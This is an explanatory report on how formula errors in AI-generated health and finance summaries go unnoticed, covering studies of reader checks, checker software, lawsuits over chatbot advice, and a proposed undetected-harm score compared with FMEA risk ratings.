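A parent who relies on an AI summary for a child's dose and uses medicine already in the house skips most of these checks.

| Check | How it could catch the 480 mg dose | If the parent acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Knows the usual dose for a child of that size | Gone |
| Pharmacist | Looks up the rule and recalculates | Gone, unless the parent calls a pharmacy |
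| Nurse | Compares the dose with the chart | Gone |
| Label or leaflet | Lists the dose or a maximum | Still there, if the parent reads it and trusts it over the chatbot |

The label may be enough for a parent to catch the error. If the pharmacy printed "240 mg twice a day" on the bottle, a parent who reads it will see the conflict without knowing any formula. The danger is greater with leftover medicine or with an over-the-counter product whose label tells parents of young children to ask a doctor.

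Many people change their medicines on a chatbot's advice. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, cite a 2024 survey of 2,406 US adults in which 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information. Nearly a third of those users, or about 7% of all the adults surveyed, had changed their medications because of what it told them. The survey doesn't show how many of the changes involved a calculation, or how many caused harm.

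Etkin and Joralemon also describe a chatbot that reported no problem with taking Paxlovid, a COVID-19 treatment, alongside the heart drug verapamil. The combination can cause dangerously low blood pressure, which they write any prescriber would recognize. This error was factual, but a patient would miss a doubled dose in the same way, especially since non-experts tend to rate inaccurate medical answers about as highly as doctors' answers.

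A doctor might still discover the problem later, because US clinicians are supposed to ask patients about everything they take, including supplements and over-the-counter products. But these questions may not reveal that a patient has stopped taking a medicine or how they worked out a dose, so Etkin and Joralemon want doctors to ask directly about chatbot advice. They cite a survey of nearly 1,700 US physicians in which 29% said no patient had ever told them about using AI.

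Clinicians also know which facts a question needs to include. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) describes a trial in which chatbots correctly diagnosed 95% of medical scenarios on their own, while members of the public who used chatbots identified the condition in 35% of cases. The trial concerned diagnosis, but a similar gap could affect doses. Language models misapply medical formulas even in tests that give them all the patient's details, and a parent might leave out the child's weight or the syrup's strength.

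### Google's liver test ranges

In January 2026, the Guardian reported that Google's AI Overviews were giving people misleading health information. For example, the Overview for the search "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" listed many numbers but didn't account for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, according to The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries*.

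The British Liver Trust (2026), a UK charity, had noticed the problem in early 2025. It said the ranges in the Overviews could differ drastically from what doctors consider normal, so someone with serious liver disease might think their result was fine and skip a follow-up appointment. The charity's Vanessa Hebditch added that the Overviews included no warning that people with serious liver disease can have normal results.

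Google removed the Overviews for that search and for "what is the normal range for liver function tests". Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) found that both searches then returned short excerpts from ordinary web pages. But Overviews still appeared for "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range" (LFT means liver function test). Google said it was reviewing those examples.

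Google would not comment on individual removals, but said its clinicians had reviewed the Guardian's examples and found that in many instances the information "was not inaccurate" and was supported by high-quality websites. It also said it makes broad improvements when Overviews miss some context. According to Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm*, Google left up other Overviews about cancer and mental health because they linked to well-known, reputable sources.

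Google's defense doesn't fully address the charity's complaint. A range that is accurate for one group of patients can still mislead someone outside it, and a link to a good website helps only people who open it.

The liver examples were an omission (age and sex) and an input error (a wrong range), not formula errors in the strict sense. A formula error would involve a calculation, such as the one for FIB-4, a score for liver scarring. FIB-4 is the patient's age times one enzyme level, divided by the platelet count and the square root of a second enzyme level. If the second level is 36, a summary that omits the square root divides by 36 instead of 6. The resulting score is one-sixth of its correct value, which would falsely reassure the patient, as a wrong range could.

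The British Liver Trust's warning was also a prediction. It explained how an AI Overview could lead to a patient being harmed, but it did not identify anyone who had skipped an appointment because of one.

### Explanations of scans

Patients can often read their scan reports online before they speak to a doctor. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models answer questions about these reports. The study used 200 real reports to generate 2,000 questions of the kind patients ask, such as where a finding is in the body. Three models answered each question twice, once with the patient's age, sex, race and insurance and once without. Another model graded all 12,000 answers, and radiologists checked a sample of 1,200.

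Grok 4 answered 94.9% of the questions accurately and completely, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 93.8% and GPT-4o mini 83.9%. The table shows where GPT-4o mini made each type of error most often.

| Type of error | What it means | Questions with the highest rate | GPT-4o mini's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leaves out part of the answer or a key detail in the report | How certain the diagnosis is | 30.2% |
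| Misinterpretation | Uses wrong medical reasoning or misjudges what a finding means | How certain the diagnosis is | 18.8% |
| Hallucination | Adds a finding or medical fact that is not in the report | Details of a finding | 12.2% |

The stronger models rarely omitted information. On questions about the certainty of a diagnosis, the omission rate was 1.0% for Claude and 0.2% for Grok. But on questions about the details of a finding, their hallucination rates were 7.5% and 6.8%. In one case, a model given the patient's age, 87, described a rib fracture that the report did not mention.

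None of these categories measures formula errors. Misinterpretation is the closest, because the model can start from the right finding and apply the wrong medical reasoning. However, the questions did not require calculations. All three models are also old by late 2026.

Serious errors were much rarer than these rates suggest. The counts for the three models add up to 146 answers with clinically significant misinformation, or 1.2% of the total, although the paper's abstract gives 131. The models rated their confidence at 8 or more out of 10 for 129 of the 146, but they gave high ratings to nearly all their answers, right or wrong, so a patient would learn almost nothing from the ratings.

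Individual radiologists also missed an average of 12.4% of the deficiencies in the answers at first. In 10 of the 65 cases where they disagreed with the AI grader, they lowered their scores after reading its reasons. Patients reading answers about scans will probably overlook more problems than radiologists do.

### Has a formula error in an AI summary injured anyone?

The best-known injuries linked to chatbots involve bad advice other than formula errors. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT about cutting chloride from his diet. He replaced table salt with sodium bromide and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations.

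Two lawsuits from 2026 make more serious claims. In one, the parents of Bowen Wan, a Seattle woman with epilepsy who died that year, are suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her seizure medicine, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions* (2026) reports that she was cutting her dose from 400 mg toward zero, which doctors called unsafe. The alleged harm came from withdrawing a medicine she needed, so correct arithmetic would not have made the schedule safe.

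The other case doesn't involve a calculation either. A Florida pastor says he nearly died from a blood clot in his lungs after ChatGPT advised him to stay mostly immobile. OpenAI disputes the broader allegations, according to MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him*.

An injury caused by a formula error would be hard to trace, so the lack of a documented case is weak evidence that these errors are harmless. DeVerna and colleagues note that a harmful drug generates a report that regulators can study, whereas a chatbot conversation usually leaves no record outside the company that runs the chatbot. The doctors who treated the man with bromide poisoning didn't learn that he had used ChatGPT until days into his treatment, and they never saw its answers.

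A child who got 480 mg twice a day could arrive at a hospital with clear signs of an overdose. The doctors would treat the overdose the same way whether the parent had misread the label, used the wrong spoon or followed a chatbot, and they might never ask about the cause. DeVerna and colleagues want patients to have a legal right to their own health conversations with AI. They also want a system that collects and investigates reports of harm. If the parent could show the conversation to a pharmacist, the pharmacist could easily find the missing division by two.

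## What helps people catch formula errors?

Readers can sometimes catch a wrong formula in an AI summary by trying different numbers and seeing how the answer changes, but not by repeating the summary's arithmetic. There is only limited evidence that design changes, checklists or lessons help lay readers with formula errors. The largest measured gains come from software. Language models do far better on medical calculations when given the formula, and one program caught nearly all of other models' mistakes on a narrow kind of loan question.

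### Checks that need no expertise

The $5,000 debt at 24% a year, compounded monthly, grows to $6,341 after one year. If a chatbot gives a borrower a different total and shows its formula, the borrower can test the formula with new numbers. If it doesn't show the formula, the borrower can ask the same question again with different numbers.

One way to check a debt formula is to set the interest rate to zero. The total should then equal the original debt. Suppose a chatbot correctly compounds a $5,000 debt to $6,341 but then adds the original $5,000 again and answers $11,341. At a zero rate, the same method gives $10,000 instead of $5,000. This check doesn't catch the error of using simple interest instead of compound interest, because both give $5,000 at a zero rate.

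Doubling the time reveals when a summary has used simple interest instead of compound interest. When interest compounds, twice the time brings more than twice the interest. The borrower needs to know that fact, but not the formula. The correct interest is $1,341 after one year and $3,042 after two. Simple interest gives $1,200 and $2,400, exactly double, so the calculation must have left out compounding. The same check works on the investment fee, where the wrong formula gave $20,000 after 10 years and $40,000 after 20.

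Following the units means checking that the rate and the time match. A chatbot that applies 24% every month has treated a yearly rate as a monthly one, and it gets $5,000 × 1.24¹², or about $66,000. This check can't catch the simple-interest error, because the units match when 24% per year is multiplied by one year. But it does catch the doubled dose of children's medicine, because the 480 mg was an amount per day and the parent had asked for the amount per dose.

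If the borrower sets an independent calculator, such as one on a bank's website, to monthly compounding, it gives $6,341 and exposes all of these errors. If they leave it on yearly compounding, it gives $6,200 for the first year and seems to confirm the simple-interest answer.

| Mistake | Total after one year | Zero rate | Double the time | Units | Calculator set to monthly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
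| Simple interest | $6,200 | Missed | Exposed | Missed | Exposed |
| Original balance counted twice | $11,341 | Exposed | Exposed | Missed | Exposed |
| Yearly rate charged every month | $66,074 | Missed | Missed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Yearly compounding (an input error) | $6,200 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Exposed |

When a rule changes at a threshold, it helps to compare the results for amounts just below and just above it. The wrong tax formula, which applied the top rate to the whole income, gives a $1,000 tax on $10,000 but about $2,000 on $10,001. A jump that large is a good reason to look up the rule, although some real benefits stop abruptly at a threshold.

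If the borrower asks the chatbot for the changed totals, it may use the right formula the second time. The two answers will then be inconsistent, so the borrower will know that one is wrong but not which. The mathematics can't show how many lay readers would remember these checks or interpret the results correctly.

### Changing how the chatbot answers

Li and colleagues tested two changes to a chatbot's answers in their follow-up to the statistics experiment, presented at CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction. They shortened the answers and made the chatbot always express uncertainty.

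The shorter responses helped learners detect errors with logical fallacies but didn't lead them to consult other resources more often. A short response could even make a formula error harder to catch if it leaves out the working, because a borrower told only "you will owe $6,200" has no formula to check.

When the chatbot always sounded uncertain, learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. Li and colleagues suggest making the uncertainty signal more credible and keeping learners engaged when they stop using the chatbot. If every answer carries a warning, learners can't use it to decide which answers to check. Learners who ignore the chatbot avoid its errors but also miss its correct explanations.

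An alternative is to vary the wording with the model's confidence. UC Irvine (2025) describes an experiment in which answers began with phrases such as "I am not sure" when the model's internal confidence was low, and reports that this wording can help people judge accuracy. It would help with formula errors only if the model is less confident when it picks the wrong formula. A model that makes the same mistake every time, as GPT-5.1 did on two mechanics questions, might well express high confidence in the wrong answer.

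General warnings can change what people do, but that doesn't mean people catch more errors. *Warning about AI fallibility increases help-seeking in a math intelligent tutor* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) reports a classroom experiment with 252 school students. Those who saw a warning that the system might make mistakes asked it for significantly more hints, although it behaved identically for both groups. Because the hints came from the same system, they weren't an independent check on its answers.

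In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), when the chatbot was wrong, people who trusted it more were less likely to reach the right answer, and people with better chatbot literacy were more likely to. This is a correlation, so teaching chatbot literacy might not help people reach the right answer. According to Stevens Institute of Technology, Tiffany Li, who led the statistics experiments, suggests holding the chatbot back until learners know the basics. That advice fits formula errors well, but it is of little use to a borrower who asks a chatbot because they don't know the basics.

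### Showing the steps behind a number

A plain description of how the AI got a figure can also help readers. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a chatbot that analyzes visits to online shops. In one example, the chatbot reports that 31.3% of users abandon their purchases after putting something in the cart. A reader who points at the number sees that the system selected mobile users in South Africa, found that 67.3% added an item and 36% reached the checkout, and subtracted the second figure from the first.

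If the system had not selected South Africa, the figure would look just as plausible, but someone reading the steps could see that it covered every country. This mistake is close to a formula error, because the data and the subtraction would be right but the procedure would be wrong.

Law and colleagues ran two online experiments with 90 people each. Participants saw figures with the steps behind them, with computer code or with no explanation. When all the figures were correct, people who saw the steps rated them as more accurate than people who saw no explanation. When some were wrong, people who saw the steps rated the wrong ones as less accurate than the other two groups did.

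This is encouraging because the participants were ordinary people online and the steps moved their ratings in the right direction both times. But people can give a figure a lower rating without rejecting it, so the result doesn't show how many would have rejected a wrong one. The method also depends on readers recognizing a bad step, so someone who doesn't know about compounding could still miss that a calculation wrongly uses simple interest.

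### Checklists and lessons about AI mistakes

A checklist can direct attention to errors that even experts overlook. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked 10 scientists with 10 to 45 years of research experience to judge AI answers to questions about their own papers. The scientists first criticized the answers freely and then went through a list of questions about possible errors.

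With the checklist, the scientists improved most at spotting invented citation details, such as false authors or page numbers. One scientist noticed these before using the checklist, and eight found them with it. They improved much less at spotting errors of substance. All 10 had already caught misinterpretations of their papers on the first pass, and the checklist added none. At first, eight scientists found answers with the right main idea but wrong details, and two reported more with the checklist.

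No group reread the answers without the checklist, so some of the improvement may have come from rereading alone. The study also reveals little about formulas. Two scientists noticed invented equations or mathematical relationships on the first pass, but the checklist had no question about them because the researchers hadn't yet identified that type of error, which they later added to their list of error types.

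A lay reader might get less from the same list. They can answer the prompt "does this paper exist?" with a search, but "is this the right formula?" gives them no way to check. A more useful question would include a test, such as "does twice the time give exactly twice the interest?"

Another approach is to teach people which subjects a model handles badly. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025), 20 people said whether they would use AI to answer each of 20 multiple-choice questions. They then learned about the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen got better at predicting when the model would fail.

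Accuracy rose from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics but fell from 50% to 31% on high school statistics and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. In the subjects where accuracy fell, people seem to have applied a lesson to questions it didn't fit.

Participants were mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, so they weren't typical lay readers, though those without graduate training in computer science improved more. The study also had no comparison group that saw the questions twice without the lesson. More importantly, it tested whether people could predict a failure from the question, not whether they could find an error in an answer.

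Stringham and colleagues were responding to a 2023 study in which similar lessons didn't make people more accurate when they answered questions with a language model's help. They argue that accuracy was the wrong measure, because someone can know that a model is unreliable on a topic and still be unable to answer the question alone. This is a fair defense of the lessons, but it leaves the borrower with the same difficulty. Someone who knows that chatbots misapply contract rules has a reason to call the lender, but still needs the lender's help to find the right total.

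Lessons can also go out of date. On a set of school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 gave at least one wrong answer for every two right ones in five topics, while the newer GPT-4o did so in only one. Advice based on the type of question may last longer. For example, the credit card study suggests being careful when an answer depends on choosing between two rules.

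### Giving the model the formula

Except where noted, the remaining results in this section come from tests of models, not readers. They matter to readers because a model that makes fewer errors leaves fewer for them to catch.

In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) examined the medical AI test that Wang and colleagues had also corrected. Doctors don't usually memorize complicated formulas, so he added the formula, the definitions of its inputs and any scoring rules to each question. On 1,100 cases, the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range Chinese model, rose from 51.9% to 81.5%. On a sample of 275 cases, the accuracy of the related GLM-4.7 rose from 36.0% to 85.5%.

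Detailed instructions for working through the problem added almost nothing, raising GLM-4.6V's score by half a point and lowering GLM-4.7's by a point and a half. The gain came from the formula itself, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that supplying it removed most formula failures. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because GLM-4.6V may have used a programming tool in some of the original runs.

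Krohn-Grimberghe found that errors in recalling formulas had effectively disappeared with GLM-4.6V. Its remaining mistakes were mostly wrong values taken from the patient's notes and imprecise arithmetic. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, solved 140 of the 198 cases that GLM-4.6V still got wrong in its best run. Krohn-Grimberghe attributed 29 of the remaining 58 cases to the model and 19 to faulty answer keys or scoring, and couldn't decide about the other 10.

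A borrower can imitate this method by pasting the interest clause and a formula from a reliable source into the chatbot. They would still have to find the right formula, but recognizing one labeled "compound interest, monthly" on a bank's website is easier than deriving it.

Turning formulas into reusable programs also helps with the arithmetic. In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 look up the rules for 55 medical calculators and write a program for each. The system tested each program on eight solved cases, and the model could repair it up to four times. A smaller model then read the patients' notes and passed the values to the programs.

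The system answered 86.7% of 1,100 cases correctly. When GPT-5.5 wrote the programs without looking up the rules or repairing its work, accuracy was 73.3%, so having a program was not enough by itself. Of the system's 146 errors, 80 came from misread notes and 66 from the programs, including problems with rounding and dates.

One program made a mistake very similar to a formula error. A patient was taking 162.935 mg of hydrocortisone, and the task was to find the equivalent dose of dexamethasone, another steroid. The program searched for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", and because the longer name contains the shorter one, it used the conversion for the wrong drug. It gave 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg. The model had read the patient's notes correctly, so checking the inputs would not have revealed the mistake.

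### Picking the wrong calculator

Even a perfect calculator gives a wrong answer if the model chooses the wrong calculator for the problem. For example, a simple-interest calculator will always return $6,200 for the credit card debt, which is wrong because the interest compounds.

Many tests name the medical calculator that the model should use. *MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) left this out and gave 23 models 118 medical tasks with deliberately vague wording. For example, a task might ask how serious a patient's risk is without naming the HEART score, which doctors use for chest pain. The models could search a patient database, look up references on the web and run programs.

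Even the best models had trouble choosing all the calculators a task required. They also tended not to use the programming tool for the arithmetic, so giving a model a calculator doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. The tasks often needed several calculators in sequence, which makes them harder than a borrower's single question.

People also find it hard to choose the right calculator. *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support* (2024) compared how well people and models choose medical calculators and concluded that the choice often requires expertise in the field. This limits how much an independent calculator can help a lay reader. A borrower can work out the settings from a card agreement, which usually states how interest compounds, but a patient's list of blood results doesn't indicate which calculator to use.

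### A program that checks other models

For some rules, software can check an answer without a person choosing the formula. *FormaFin* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) did this for corporate loans. These loans often include conditions called covenants, such as a rule that a company's debt must not exceed three times its earnings. The software checked answers about whether the company complied, how far its earnings could fall before it broke the rule, and how much more it could borrow.

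FormaFin uses a small language model to translate the covenant into a logical formula once. A program called a solver then applies the formula exactly to the company's figures. To check another model's answer, FormaFin compares it with the solver's and flags any difference.

Hall and Eiers trained the small model with a test much like the threshold check for readers. If the limit is 3.0, the solver tries ratios of 2.94, 3.0 and 3.06, and a correct formula must allow the first two and reject the third. Accuracy was 94.8% with this test and 91.4% when they instead rewarded formulas that another AI model judged to be right. The remaining errors were small, such as a wrong threshold, and only running the formula at the limit revealed them. This supports testing a formula with numbers instead of just reading it, although the evidence comes from AI models rather than people.

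On 2,527 questions about 143 covenants, FormaFin caught 95.6% to 99.7% of the errors made by seven other models. It also flagged 4.3% to 5.7% of their correct answers. The table shows the results for three of the models as counts per 1,000 answers.

| Model checked | Wrong answers | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers flagged | Share of flags that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 759 | 757 | 13 | 2% |
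| Llama-3.3-70B | 220 | 218 | 43 | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 29 | 55 | 66% |

The false flag rate barely changes from one model to the next, yet nearly every flag on Mistral's answers points to a real error, while two-thirds of the flags on Claude's answers are false alarms. As models make fewer errors, a checker has to become more accurate to remain as useful.

Hall and Eiers reduced the false alarms by training two versions of the small model and using a formula only when the solver proved that both versions agreed. The formulas that passed this check covered 89% of the questions, and on those the system flagged at most 0.8% of correct answers. An analyst would have to review each covenant behind the other 11%, but only once.

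These results cover every kind of wrong answer, not just formula errors. The answer key came from two AI models rather than experts. One was Claude Sonnet 5.5, so its own score may be inflated. The test kept only the covenants on which the two models agreed, which probably made it easier. The small model's accuracy was 88.8% on covenants with changing dates or special conditions and 96.3% on the rest.

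### What checking costs

*Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2023) discusses tools that help people double-check AI output, which it calls co-audit tools. It argues that a tool for frequent spot checks must take little effort to use, like a spelling checker, while a formal review can be more thorough. The checks on the debt are easy enough for frequent use only if a reader can do them in a minute or two.

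Suppose a check takes five minutes and always exposes a formula error. If 15% of answers contain one, the low estimate for credit card questions, a reader will spend about 33 minutes checking for each error found. At the 2% rate for the self-contained finance questions, the time per error rises to more than four hours. That is too long for a two-month loan, where simple interest is off by $2, but a single five-minute check is clearly worthwhile for a five-year debt, where it is off by $5,405.

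False alarms waste time and can make people stop checking. The engineering students rejected 21% of correct solutions, about four times FormaFin's usual rate. A lay reader who rejects a correct answer may also replace it with a worse one.

A checker can do the most damage when people trust it completely. Krohn-Grimberghe found 20 errors in the medical test's own calculators. Because of a misspelled label, one calculator gave no points for liver disease to patients who had it. Another used a factor of 0.13 instead of 2.4 to convert patches of fentanyl, a strong opioid, into an equivalent amount of morphine. He also raised the blood urea threshold in the CURB-65 pneumonia score from 19 to 20, although the earlier example counted 20 as a model's mistake. Published sources therefore disagree even about simple rules.

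Passing many tests doesn't remove this risk. Hall and Eiers found that about one in eight formulas that passed every test was still wrong in some other case, usually because it applied a covenant before its effective date.

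## How can a score count how hard an error is to detect?

A score can take account of detection by counting only the errors that readers miss, weighted by the harm each one does. The result is the undetected harm. For each type of error, multiply its frequency by the share that readers miss and by its severity, then add up the results:

undetected harm = sum over error types of [frequency × (1 − detection rate) × severity]

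Accuracy depends only on the frequencies, so a more accurate model can still leave more undetected harm.

### A more accurate model with a worse score

Suppose models A and B each answer 1,000 questions, with at most one error per answer. A makes 60 errors and B makes 40, so A is 94% accurate and B is 96% accurate. Suppose also that every error does the same harm, and that readers catch 80% of invented facts and 15% of formula errors, the same assumed rates as in the earlier example of a model with 100 errors.

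| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts made | 50 | 10 |
| Invented facts missed by readers | 10 | 2 |
| Formula errors made | 10 | 30 |
| Formula errors missed by readers | 8.5 | 25.5 |
| All errors made | 60 | 40 |
| All errors missed by readers | 18.5 | 27.5 |

B makes a third fewer errors than A but leaves almost 50% more of them undetected.

The ranking changes if readers are better at catching formula errors. If readers catch 60% of these errors, A leaves 10 invented facts and 4 formula errors undetected, while B leaves 2 and 12, so both total 14. Above 60%, B is better on both accuracy and undetected harm.

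A invents 40 more facts than B, and B makes 20 more formula errors than A, so the models tie when readers miss formula errors twice as often as invented facts. In this example, readers miss 20% of invented facts, so the models tie when readers miss 40% of formula errors.

Severity can change the ranking too. If an invented fact did more than about 2.1 times as much harm as a formula error, A would have the worse score even if readers caught only 15% of formula errors.

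Using the average harm and average detection rate for each error type can distort the score, because large errors are often both more harmful and easier to notice. Suppose a model makes two formula errors. One costs $10 and nobody catches it, while the other costs $5,000 and half of readers catch it. The expected harm is $10 + $2,500 = $2,510. But the average detection rate is 25% and the average cost is $2,505, so using the averages gives 2 × 0.75 × $2,505, or about $3,758. Treating small and large formula errors as separate types avoids this problem.

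### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers combine the same three factors in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, traces the method to a 1949 US military standard. Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s, and hospitals adopted it in the 1990s.

A team lists the ways a product or process could fail and rates each one from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection. *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* (Waseem, Ul Islam and colleagues, 2025) defines a detection rating of 1 to 3 as "easily detectable" and 10 as "almost undetectable". The team multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, then addresses the failures with the highest numbers first.

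A hospital in eastern China used this method to improve how it handles tissue samples analyzed during surgery. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Failure mode and effects analysis-guided digital redesign of the intraoperative frozen-section specimen* that incomplete or mismatched records got the highest number, 9 × 5 × 7 = 315. A wrong specimen name, body site or side got 10 × 4 × 7 = 280, despite having the highest possible severity rating.

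After the hospital introduced barcodes, training and live monitoring, the share of accurate handover records rose from 75% to 99%. The study had no control group, so something else may have contributed. It also didn't compare the product with another way of ranking failures, so the improvement doesn't show that the ranking was right.

### Why multiplying ratings goes wrong

Suppose a team rates two possible errors in AI summaries. A wrong dose formula gets 8 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 9 for detection. An outdated card fee gets 4, 6 and 6. Multiplying the three ratings gives 144 for each error, so the team would give them equal priority.

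Real quantities could give a very different result. Suppose the dose error does $10,000 of harm and occurs once in 1,000 answers, and 90% of readers miss it. The fee error does $100 of harm and occurs 20 times in 1,000 answers, and half of readers miss it. The undetected harm per 1,000 answers is then $9,000 for the dose error and $1,000 for the fee error.

The product hides this difference because the ratings are ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Here it is 100 times as bad. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, conclude that multiplying such ranks is mathematically invalid. They draw on an earlier critique by Bowles, which points out several odd results:

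- Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 are possible products. The highest is 1,000 and the next is 900, with nothing in between.
- Many different risks share a number. For example, 24 combinations of ratings give 120.
- A one-point change can have a large or small effect. Raising severity from 3 to 4 adds 64 points when the other ratings are both 8. Raising it from 8 to 9 adds only 24 points when the others are 3 and 8, although both failures started at 192.

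The undetected harm formula also multiplies three numbers, but it avoids this problem if they are a count, a proportion and an amount of harm. If someone rates severity from 1 to 10 instead, part of the problem comes back.

### What the car industry uses now

In 2019 the car industry replaced the product of the ratings with a lookup table called Action Priority. AIAG (2019), a US industry group, and its German counterpart, the VDA, published the table in a joint handbook. One aim was to end confusion among suppliers who had to use separate American and German rating tables, according to VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023).

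The table gives every combination of ratings a high, medium or low priority. Severity matters most, then occurrence, then detection. Gray (2019), in *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook*, explains that multiplying the three ratings weights them equally and can't distinguish between different risks that have the same product.

Quality Digest (2020) compares two failures rated for severity, occurrence and detection. The first, rated 10, 8 and 3, can kill a customer, while the second, rated 3, 8 and 10, can cause only minor annoyance. Multiplying the ratings gives 240 for both. The old method partly dealt with this by requiring attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its total score.

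The priorities below come from the version of the table that Barsalou prints.

| Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product | Action Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 2 | 120 | High |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 120 | Low |
| 10 | 8 | 3 | 240 | High |
| 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 | Medium |
| 8 | 2 | 9 | 144 | Medium |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 144 | Medium |

The new method separates the failures with products of 120 and 240, but not the dose and fee errors, which both have a product of 144. If the team raised the dose error's severity from 8 to 9, its priority would become high.

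Detection has the least weight overall, but it can determine the priority of severe, rare failures. With a severity of 9 or 10 and an occurrence of 2 or 3, the priority is low for detection ratings up to 4, medium for 5 and 6, and high from 7 upward. With an occurrence of 1, the priority is always low, even if the failure is deadly and almost undetectable.

To see how much the change matters, Barsalou generated 10,000 random combinations of ratings. Action Priority marked 3,199 of them as high. Acting on every product of 100 or more would have missed 249 of those and included 625 that Action Priority marked as low. Real failures don't have random ratings, so the proportions would differ in practice.

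SAE International's *J1739* (2021), another FMEA standard, also introduced Action Priority but lets teams keep using the product. The hospital study from October 2026 still used the product.

Action Priority can help developers decide which errors to fix first, but it can't replace undetected harm as a score for comparing models. Nobody can say whether three medium priorities are worse than one high priority, because the labels don't measure amounts of risk.

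### When the detection rating is a guess

FMEA teams usually base detection ratings on judgment, and experts can be inconsistent. Waseem and colleagues used expert opinion and published research to rate failures in health data systems. They gave data corruption a detection rating of 8 because small corruptions often go unnoticed. They gave data integrity problems a 3, although they describe these problems as including unnoticed corruption.

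Shebl and colleagues compared experts' ratings with reported incidents. Two teams at English hospitals had used FMEA to study how staff give two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Of the 22 relevant incidents in the hospitals' records, nine were of types that neither team had listed, and seven of those nine were missed doses. For the types the teams had listed, the teams' occurrence ratings had little relationship with how often staff reported them.

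The sample is small, and incident reports are a flawed check on FMEA. Staff can report only the failures they notice, so the records will be least complete for failures that are hard to detect. The analysis still clearly failed on the missing doses, because staff had noticed and reported them.

Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, made a similar judgment about AI feedback on statistics exercises. Seventy students at LMU Munich took a mock exam, and GPT-4, which was given the correct solutions, commented on their answers. Of the 2,389 comments, 167 (7%) contained an error.

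The researchers sorted the common errors by how easily they thought students would notice them. One easy error to notice was rejecting an answer of €0.30 because the solution was written as 30 cents, since a student could see that the amounts were the same. Wrong explanations in convincing language were classed as hard to notice because they could give students a false idea without their realizing it.

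Some of the errors were similar to formula errors. In 30 comments, GPT-4 treated a yes-or-no variable (whether a household had children) as the number of children, so it explained the result by the wrong rule. In another 14, it showed one valid formula for the chi-squared statistic but explained the steps of another. A student who compared the formula with the explanation could notice the mismatch, but would need to know both methods to understand it.

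Herklotz and colleagues did not test whether any student noticed these errors, but they suggest having students flag errors in future work. In a separate survey, 93% of the students who had taken the mock exam found the feedback useful, but they may have either missed the errors or noticed them and still found the rest helpful. The two groups are a sensible prediction, but a detection rate would have to be measured, and the 167 faulty comments would be good material for that.

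### How to measure a detection rate

Researchers can measure detection most reliably by planting errors of similar size in correct summaries. They could start with summaries about debts, fees, taxes and doses, then make versions with a wrong formula, a wrong input or an invented fact.

Each person should see only one version of a summary, because comparing two would help reveal the error. Participants should be real lay readers. A short quiz could check their knowledge of the subject, but it should come at the end, because a question about compound interest, for example, would alert them to the formula.

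The study needs separate groups for natural reading and prompted checking. The natural group would use the summaries for a task, such as choosing a loan, without being warned about possible errors. The researchers would count an error as caught if someone rejected or corrected the figure, even if they didn't report it. The prompted group would judge whether each summary was correct and explain what was wrong. The undetected harm formula should use the natural group's rate because it describes ordinary use. The prompted group's rate shows how many errors people would still miss if everyone checked.

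Both groups also need correct summaries, because a 15% detection rate doesn't show that readers can spot errors if they also reject 15% of correct answers. False alarms also have drawbacks that the measure of undetected harm leaves out. At a false alarm rate of 10%, readers would reject 94 of model A's correct answers and 96 of model B's, far more than the errors they would miss.

Research on translation gives an idea of how much error detection depends on the reader and the task. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had professional linguists mark the errors in 600 English-to-Russian translations, then measured how many of those errors other people also marked.

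| Who looked for errors | Share of all errors marked | Share of major errors marked |
|---|---|---|
| Other professional linguists, with two translations of each text | 46.8% | 65.3% |
| People fluent in English without translation training, with two translations | 39.3% | 55.7% |
| The same kind of reader, with one translation | 31.8% | 49.8% |
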